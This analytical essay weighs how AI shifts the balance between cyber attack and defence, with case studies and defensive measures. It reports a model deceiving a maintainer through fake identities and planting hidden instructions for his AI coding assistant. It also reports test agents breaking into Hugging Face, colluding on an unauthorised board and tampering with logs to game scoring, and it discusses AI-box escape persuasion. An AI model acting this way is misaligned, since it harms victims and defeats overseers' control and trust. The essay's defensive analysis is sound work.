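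Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the update. The agent had also sent the maintainer and another developer deceptive emails, some with malicious downloads. In a message on another of the maintainer's projects, it had hidden instructions for his AI coding assistant, which could act with some of his authority and would not need to be persuaded as a person would.

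The episode is good evidence that a model can carry on a deception with several identities and adapt it when someone objects. It isn't evidence of unusual persuasive skill, since the agent failed and a student caught it. People have carried out the same plan much better. Mythos 5's attempt lasted about three days, whereas someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a compression program, while other accounts, apparently fake, pressed its tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and released versions with a hidden back door in early 2024. An engineer discovered it only because some logins had become about half a second slower. The danger with AI is that one attacker could patiently run hundreds of identities, each making useful contributions to a different project.

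Later tests suggest that the result depended on the model's willingness to deceive as well as its ability. When Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The lower figures are reassuring about accidents but not about misuse, because an attacker who wants a deceptive agent would choose or train a willing one.

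### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Even a superhuman persuader may often fail, because people differ in what moves them, can refuse without giving a reason, and can check claims in ways the persuader doesn't control. Demir's test of the code, for example, produced evidence that nobody could explain away. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. About half of those who talked to the AI system therefore still didn't support the policy. The researchers also point out that a persuasive AI system may not be able to reach people, since many platforms check identities before anyone can send a message.

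An attacker who can target many people doesn't need to succeed with most of them. At Hoxhunt's 2025 rates, and if recipients act independently, messages to 100 employees would get at least one click 94 per cent of the time when AI wrote them and 90 per cent when professionals did, so the difference in quality hardly matters at that scale. Attackers also need more than a click, and one employee who reports the message can warn the rest, although it may already have reached everyone.

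Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of people would never grant an unexpected request for access, whoever made it, and that a perfectly persuasive attacker could win over everyone else. The attacker would succeed 40 per cent of the time against one randomly chosen person. If any of five administrators could grant the access, the success rate would rise to 92 per cent. If two particular people both had to agree, it would fall to 16 per cent. A limit on how many people can be persuaded would therefore protect an organisation only if the attacker couldn't get access without the people who refuse.

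Greater skill at manipulation matters most when access depends on one careful person, such as the sole maintainer of a program or the operator of a confined AI system. Nobody has measured whether AI can win over such people when the best human deceivers can't. A direct test would be hard to run because someone who has refused one attempt can't be tested with another under the same conditions.

### The AI-box role plays

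The best-known test of whether an AI could persuade its operators to release it dates from 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to answer people who were sure they would never let a dangerous AI system out of a sealed computer. He played the AI, a volunteer played its gatekeeper, and they talked by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky won if the gatekeeper agreed to let the AI out. By his own account, he won the first two games and one of three later games played for larger stakes.

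The players agreed not to publish the transcripts, so nobody else can tell whether Yudkowsky found an argument that would work on a real operator or one that only works in a game, such as the claim that a win would make people take the risk more seriously. The gatekeepers were volunteers who knew that nothing would happen if they gave in. Even if they were typical of operators, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. The games do count against the claim that nobody would ever give in, but they can't show that AI persuades better than people do, because a person played the AI.

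Operators today also tend to give models a lot of access from the start. Testers at AISI deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, so it didn't have to persuade anyone to do it.

### Taking the decision away from the person deceived

Some procedures still protect access when the person who holds it has been deceived. They also matter for ordinary attacks. CSIS reports that weak identity controls played a material role in almost 90 per cent of the investigations by Palo Alto Networks, a security company.

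A **passkey** replaces a password with a secret key stored on the user's phone, computer or security token. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the key it created for that site's address. On a fake site the address doesn't match, so the browser won't use the key, however convincing the page looks. The user also can't read the key out over the phone. Even an attacker who fools someone into trying to log in therefore gets nothing he can use on the real site.

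Attackers can still get around passkeys. A help desk may register a new device for anyone who convincingly claims to have lost the old one, and many services still accept a password as a fallback. Malware on a user's machine can steal the token that keeps them logged in. A North Korean worker hired under a false name receives a genuine passkey from his employer, so the company has to check his identity before it hires him.

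In a **call-back**, an employee who gets an unusual request ends the conversation and rings the supposed sender on a number from the company's own records. The quality of a deepfake doesn't matter, because the employee doesn't have to judge it. A call-back might well have prevented Arup's $25 million loss. It fails if the attacker has taken over the phone line or changed the number in the records, or if the sender is real but is unknowingly passing on someone else's false request. A hurried employee may also skip it, unless the payment system requires a record of the call.

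**Two-person approval** requires two people to agree separately before a system releases a payment or accepts a change. In the invented example, it cut the attacker's chance from 40 to 16 per cent. If the second person copies the first person's decision half the time, the chance rises to 28 per cent. Both people may also rely on the same false information. A small project may have no second maintainer, and the attacker may try to supply one. The Lena Brandt account offered a false second opinion, and Jia Tan gained the authority to approve changes. The rule therefore has to define who counts as an independent approver and how to verify that the person is real.

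Operators of AI systems can do the equivalent by setting limits on what an agent can reach before it starts, so that nobody has to judge its requests one by one. AISI wrote that its narrow escapes had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", and it is adding finer controls on which parts of the internet its agents can use. These controls are only as good as the list of permitted sites. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed, and many of those tools are on GitHub.

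## Whether live defence can stop a fast attacker

An intruder who gets past the access controls, or past the people who hold access, still has to reach his goal before somebody stops him. In Ireland, the defenders had about six weeks to stop the attack between when the antivirus program detected two attack tools and when the criminals encrypted the network. If someone had disconnected the infected computer in April, working faster in May would probably not have helped the criminals.

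### From an alert to a disconnected machine

Computers keep logs of events such as logins, programs starting and connections to other machines. Security software compares these logs with known signs of attack and with normal behaviour, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. An analyst then checks whether the alert is genuine. If it is, the defenders isolate the machine by cutting its network connections, and disable any credentials the intruder may have stolen. They usually also rebuild the machine from a clean copy, in case the intruder has left a way back in.

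Software can record an event, raise an alert or isolate a machine within seconds. Deciding whether an alert is real takes longer, because attacks are rare and most alerts are false. In an invented example, a company's computers record 10 million events a day, and an intruder causes 100 of them. The software flags 99 per cent of the intruder's events and only one in 10,000 of the harmless ones. That produces 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so an analyst who picks an alert at random has about a 9 per cent chance of finding an attack.

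Defenders can greatly reduce false alarms by combining signals. If each of three signals appears by chance on one machine in 100 every day, a company with 10,000 machines will get 100 false alarms a day from each signal. If the signals are independent, all three will appear by chance on the same machine on the same day only about once every 100 days.

Someone may then have to approve the response. These invented timings show how much the total depends on the steps that wait for people:

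| Step | People check and approve | AI checks, a person approves | AI checks, software acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Alert waits for a check and gets one | 60 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Manager approves isolation | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | None |
| Software isolates the machine | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 93 minutes | 34 minutes | 4 minutes |

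According to CrowdStrike, criminals' average breakout time, the time they take to move from the first machine they break into to a second, was 29 minutes. If AI did the checking but a manager still had to approve the response, the average intruder would reach the second machine before defenders responded. Without the approval step, defenders would stop the average intruder but not the fastest one CrowdStrike recorded, who took 27 seconds.

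### Letting software act alone

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, which also promotes a Google product for automated defence, argues that people can't defend at human speed against threats that move at machine speed. The timings above support a narrower claim. People can't approve each action during the attack, but they can still decide in advance what the defence software may do.

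Organisations hesitate to go that far because a wrong response can do serious damage. An employee loses an hour if software wrongly isolates their laptop, but patients may suffer if it wrongly isolates a hospital's prescribing system. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that the wrong defensive action in such places can be as disruptive as the attack. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, with no attacker involved. An intruder who learns how the automatic responses work might also trigger them on purpose, for example by faking an attack from a server that the company can't do without.

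Attackers have much less to lose than defenders when an action goes wrong. A criminal who accidentally crashes a victim's server has wasted one opportunity. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He thinks organisational politics hold defenders back more than technical problems do, so automated defence may struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks. The NCSC has outlined a way to estimate the risk of each defensive action so that organisations can automate the safest ones first. The safest actions often involve advising a person rather than changing a system. Chismon wants research into proving that an action is safe. For example, AI could analyse traffic logs to show that a company knows every route its customers connect by, so that it can close the other routes without fear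 of cutting anyone off.

### Why haste leaves traces

Attackers who use AI to move quickly are, for now, fairly easy to notice. In November 2026 Google reported that criminals had adopted several free tools, previously used by security testers, that coordinate AI agents to break into systems. According to Help Net Security, the FBI warned that attackers had used the best known of these, ARTEX, since at least August against targets including banks, government bodies, hospitals and energy companies. Google found that such tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that help defenders catch them.

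Attacking quickly leaves traces. Many attempts fail, and each failure may add an entry to a log. An employee might log in to five machines in a day, so an account that tries 500 in an hour stands out even if the password is correct. A hurried intruder also has no time to learn what normal activity looks like on that network. But the tools use language models to write a new attack program for each use, so a defender can't block it by recognising a file seen before. Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam told Infosecurity Magazine that defenders could instead watch for suspicious behaviour, such as unfamiliar tools, odd access to data or a sudden rise in activity.

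Defenders can make haste riskier for an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes advice that the NCSC issued on 24 November. It includes limiting how many requests each account can make and placing "honeytokens", false credentials or files that no legitimate user would touch. Suppose an intruder finds 50 passwords, three of which are decoys. Testing all 50 is certain to set off an alarm, while testing two at random has a 12 per cent chance of doing so. In this case the risk depends on how many passwords he tests rather than how long he takes, so working faster does not help him avoid detection.

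Limiting each account's request rate works less well against a swarm of agents. If each account can make 100 requests a minute, 700 agents with one account each can make 70,000. This is presumably why the NCSC also recommends slowing the creation of new accounts.

Google expects attackers' tools to become stealthier as the models improve, and some attackers have a strong reason to wait for that. Google's *The evolving role of the red team* explains that attackers with a particular target are reluctant to hand important steps to unpredictable agents, because the noise could make them lose expensive tools or access they worked hard to get. Ransomware groups accept the noise because they make their money from a high volume of attacks.

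A stealthy AI attacker would have to give up some speed, but perhaps little of its advantage over people. It could make decisions in seconds and then act at the pace of an ordinary employee. An agent working this way in Ireland would still have avoided the idle month. But an alert team would have time to catch it if they had any sign to look for. Irregular found little improvement in evading detection between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so models that get better at breaking in don't seem to become stealthier automatically.

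### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, whose staff were defending a live network. The agents were taking a security test in which they were supposed to work separately. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

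The agents entered through the system Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They gained greater control of the machines there, collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with its own AI, using a language model to sort security records, and that a combination of signals revealed it. Staff then closed the way in, removed the intruders, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing stolen credentials.

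Live defence therefore worked, but by the time the defenders acted, the agents had reached some internal datasets and several of Hugging Face's credentials. The company later changed its alerting so that serious signals reach responders within minutes, which suggests that the delay was partly in getting alerts from the software to people. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. But the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so they had little reason to alter anything. The limited damage is weak evidence that the defence would have stopped an attacker who was trying to cause more.

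AI saved the defenders a good deal of work after the attack. Analysis agents used a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions to reconstruct the timeline, identify the affected credentials and separate real activity from decoys. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they blocked some of its requests because the log contained genuine attack commands. The company then switched to GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports the company's advice that defenders have such a model ready before an incident.

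Records are useful only if the intruder can't change them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to deceive the test's scoring system. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. These were records of the test, not Hugging Face's security logs, but a company that keeps its logs on the machines under attack faces the same danger.

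The attack worked largely because it used many agents and many machines. The agents acted through temporary machines, so blocking one machine would have achieved little, and the message board let hundreds of agents use what one had found. They took 17,000 actions over 48 hours, or about six a minute, which ordinary attack software can easily exceed. But a simple program couldn't have chosen the next step based on what it found on each machine.

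The attack also took skill, since the agents had to find usable flaws and turn a little access into much more, but skilled people do this too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that systems for processing datasets get almost no security scrutiny, so a human team that looked there might have found the same way in. A human group would have struggled to assemble 700 hackers for a weekend, but a much smaller one could probably have reached the same datasets. Under the human-team test, the intrusion is good evidence that agents can work at scale and without human direction, but weak evidence of a new capability.

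### Large targets and neglected ones

Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), he argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI is much better at detection. He calls the result an "Automation Gap" and thinks it widens as the stakes rise. Organisations with more to lose tend to be larger, so they have more data for their detection systems to learn from. Attacking them also takes more originality and cunning, which he thinks language models lack. Automating might even make a skilled state agency less effective, since a model can produce false information at a critical moment.

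He finds support in the best-known AI attacks up to early 2026. The espionage group GTG-1002 failed against most of its targets, he argues, because it used public tools that well-equipped defenders recognise. A small group that used Claude and ChatGPT against the Mexican government stole 150 gigabytes of data, but had to write more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, people using traditional methods had stolen over 15 times as much from the same government. The comparison is weak, because the amount of data stolen depends largely on what the intruders found.

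Maschmeyer wrote in April 2026, before Astra built a working attack on a hardened browser and AISI reported original research by two models. His claim that language models can do only simple or derivative technical work is now hard to maintain. Those tests don't contradict his view that models are bad at hiding, because nobody was watching for an intruder. The noisy tools that Google found support that view, and so does Hugging Face's use of AI to notice the intrusion. But the agents still had a weekend inside a well-equipped technology company, so better detection is far from complete protection.

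Size is also a poor guide to how well an organisation defends itself. The HSE was very large, but its security software was set to monitor threats without blocking them. Maschmeyer's forecast depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find, and he acknowledges that bureaucracy often slows this down.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, focus on organisations that don't meet that condition. What they call "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication. Such firms have often survived because there are too few skilled criminals to attack them all, and because many aren't worth a skilled criminal's time.

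Cheap AI labour changes that calculation. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5 per cent chance of earning $20,000, so it is worth $1,000 on average. A criminal won't attack if it costs $5,000 in skilled labour but will if it costs $50 in tokens, so the firm becomes a target even though its security hasn't changed. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to produce exploits sooner, so a firm that matches today's best patching times may still be too slow.

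Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders independently find and fix a share *d*. Attackers can then use 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws. If both sides find 10 per cent, attackers have nine usable flaws. If both find 50 per cent, they have 25, and if both find 99 per cent, they have about one. A neglected organisation never reaches that last stage. If attackers find 90 per cent of its flaws and it still fixes only 10 per cent, they have 81 usable flaws.

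Maschmeyer largely agrees about these organisations. He expects criminals with common tools to do the most harm to "soft" targets that can't afford advanced defences. According to techUK, the NCSC also warns in its annual review of a widening gap between organisations that strengthen their defences with AI and those with weak security. The main disagreement is about how many organisations belong in each group. The British survey suggests that most British businesses are closer to Murphy and Stone's description.

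Whether AI will help attackers or defenders more may have no single answer. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine common reasons to think that attackers have the advantage and nine to think that defenders do, then considered how AI might affect each one. He concluded that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single verdict, and he describes his assessments as preliminary. Defenders benefit from the fact that attacks take time, an advantage that faster AI would reduce. They can also observe their own networks, which AI should make easier. Attackers benefit because defences have to work reliably and defenders have more bureaucracy, and faster software does little to change either.

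Two seemingly contradictory arguments on Lohn's list can both be true at different stages of an attack: attackers need only one success, and they have to get through every defence. An intruder needs only one way into a network, but once inside he has to take many steps, and the defenders need to notice only one of them. If he takes 20 steps with a 5 per cent chance of discovery at each, they have a 64 per cent chance of noticing him, but that helps them only if they respond before the last step.

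### What an attacker needs besides an exploit

Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that better tools won't automatically lead to more attacks, although the discussion so far has assumed they will. Attackers want money, information or influence, he points out, and choose the easiest way to get it. Most already succeed with deceptive emails, stolen passwords and published flaws, so they don't need a machine that finds new flaws. Using a new exploit against a real target also takes skill and infrastructure, such as servers that investigators can't easily trace. Criminals then have to turn stolen access into money, which may mean finding a buyer or negotiating a ransom.

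Saxe supports this by arguing that convincing chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes have been cheap for some time but have produced much less fraud and misinformation than people forecast. A reader of his essay disagreed, citing FBI figures in which reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. But losses had already reached about $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Reported losses grew by about 57 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022 and by about 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. These totals cover many kinds of crime and depend on victims reporting them, so they can't show that AI had no effect, but they don't show the surge that the reader saw in them.

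The argument is weaker when the lack of an exploit is what stops an attacker, as it may be for a spy agency trying to enter one hardened network. Saxe allows for this by asking which groups a better model would help, and what they would do that they couldn't do before.

It also assumes a human attacker. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so because it might help them with their task, even though the intrusion offered no profit to any criminal. They didn't need a buyer for what they took, and they had no fear of arrest, which Murphy and Stone list among the limits on human crime. OpenAI was already supplying their computing power, and they used public services to control the attack.

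Part of Saxe's reasoning still holds. Like criminals, the agents had a goal and chose means that seemed to serve it, and their ability to write exploits would have harmed nobody without that goal. But such agents get their goals from training and from the tasks people give them, so the habits of criminals are a poor guide to how often the agents will attack or whom. The rate would depend more on how many capable agents are running, how readily they break rules to finish a task, and how well their operators confine them. An agent that escapes its operator entirely would have to buy or steal computing power, so Saxe's point about infrastructure would apply to it much as it does to a criminal.

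### The NCSC's advice

In December 2026, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to know what they have connected and who is responsible for it. It also told them to fix vulnerabilities within hours, watch continuously for intruders, and be able to isolate and recover a compromised system while essential services keep running. The list reported by Infosecurity Magazine ends with familiar measures such as passkeys, protected administrator accounts, tested backups and incident rehearsals, and Peter Haigh said only the urgency was new.

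The NCSC expects old measures to work because of what it has seen in recent attacks. Since September it had recorded several incidents involving autonomous attack tools, some of which disrupted the victims' operations. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that the tools mostly exploited neglected weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, and that a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes. The owners of those systems had relied on nobody looking for such weaknesses, and the speed and scale of attacks have made that unsafe without any new method of attack.

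This advice fits the view that AI mainly speeds up hacking, but it would make sense on the other views too. A new kind of attack can't reach a disconnected service, and a tested backup restores data whatever method the intruder used. Behavioural monitoring may also catch someone who got in by an unknown route, because they still have to open files and use accounts. Patching is the main exception, since it doesn't fix a flaw that the developer hasn't discovered. If AI made attacks through unknown flaws common, organisations would have to rely more on measures that limit what intruders can do after they get in.

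The attacker's speed matters most for the deadlines, and many organisations are far from meeting them. A firm that now patches within two weeks would have to work 28 times faster to do it in 12 hours, and most British businesses don't even have a policy of patching within two weeks. The firm would also have to watch its network at weekends, which is when the agents moved through Hugging Face's. A small firm may never manage either. Taking an unneeded service off the internet is much easier, because the firm has to do it only once and the protection doesn't depend on reacting faster than the attacker.
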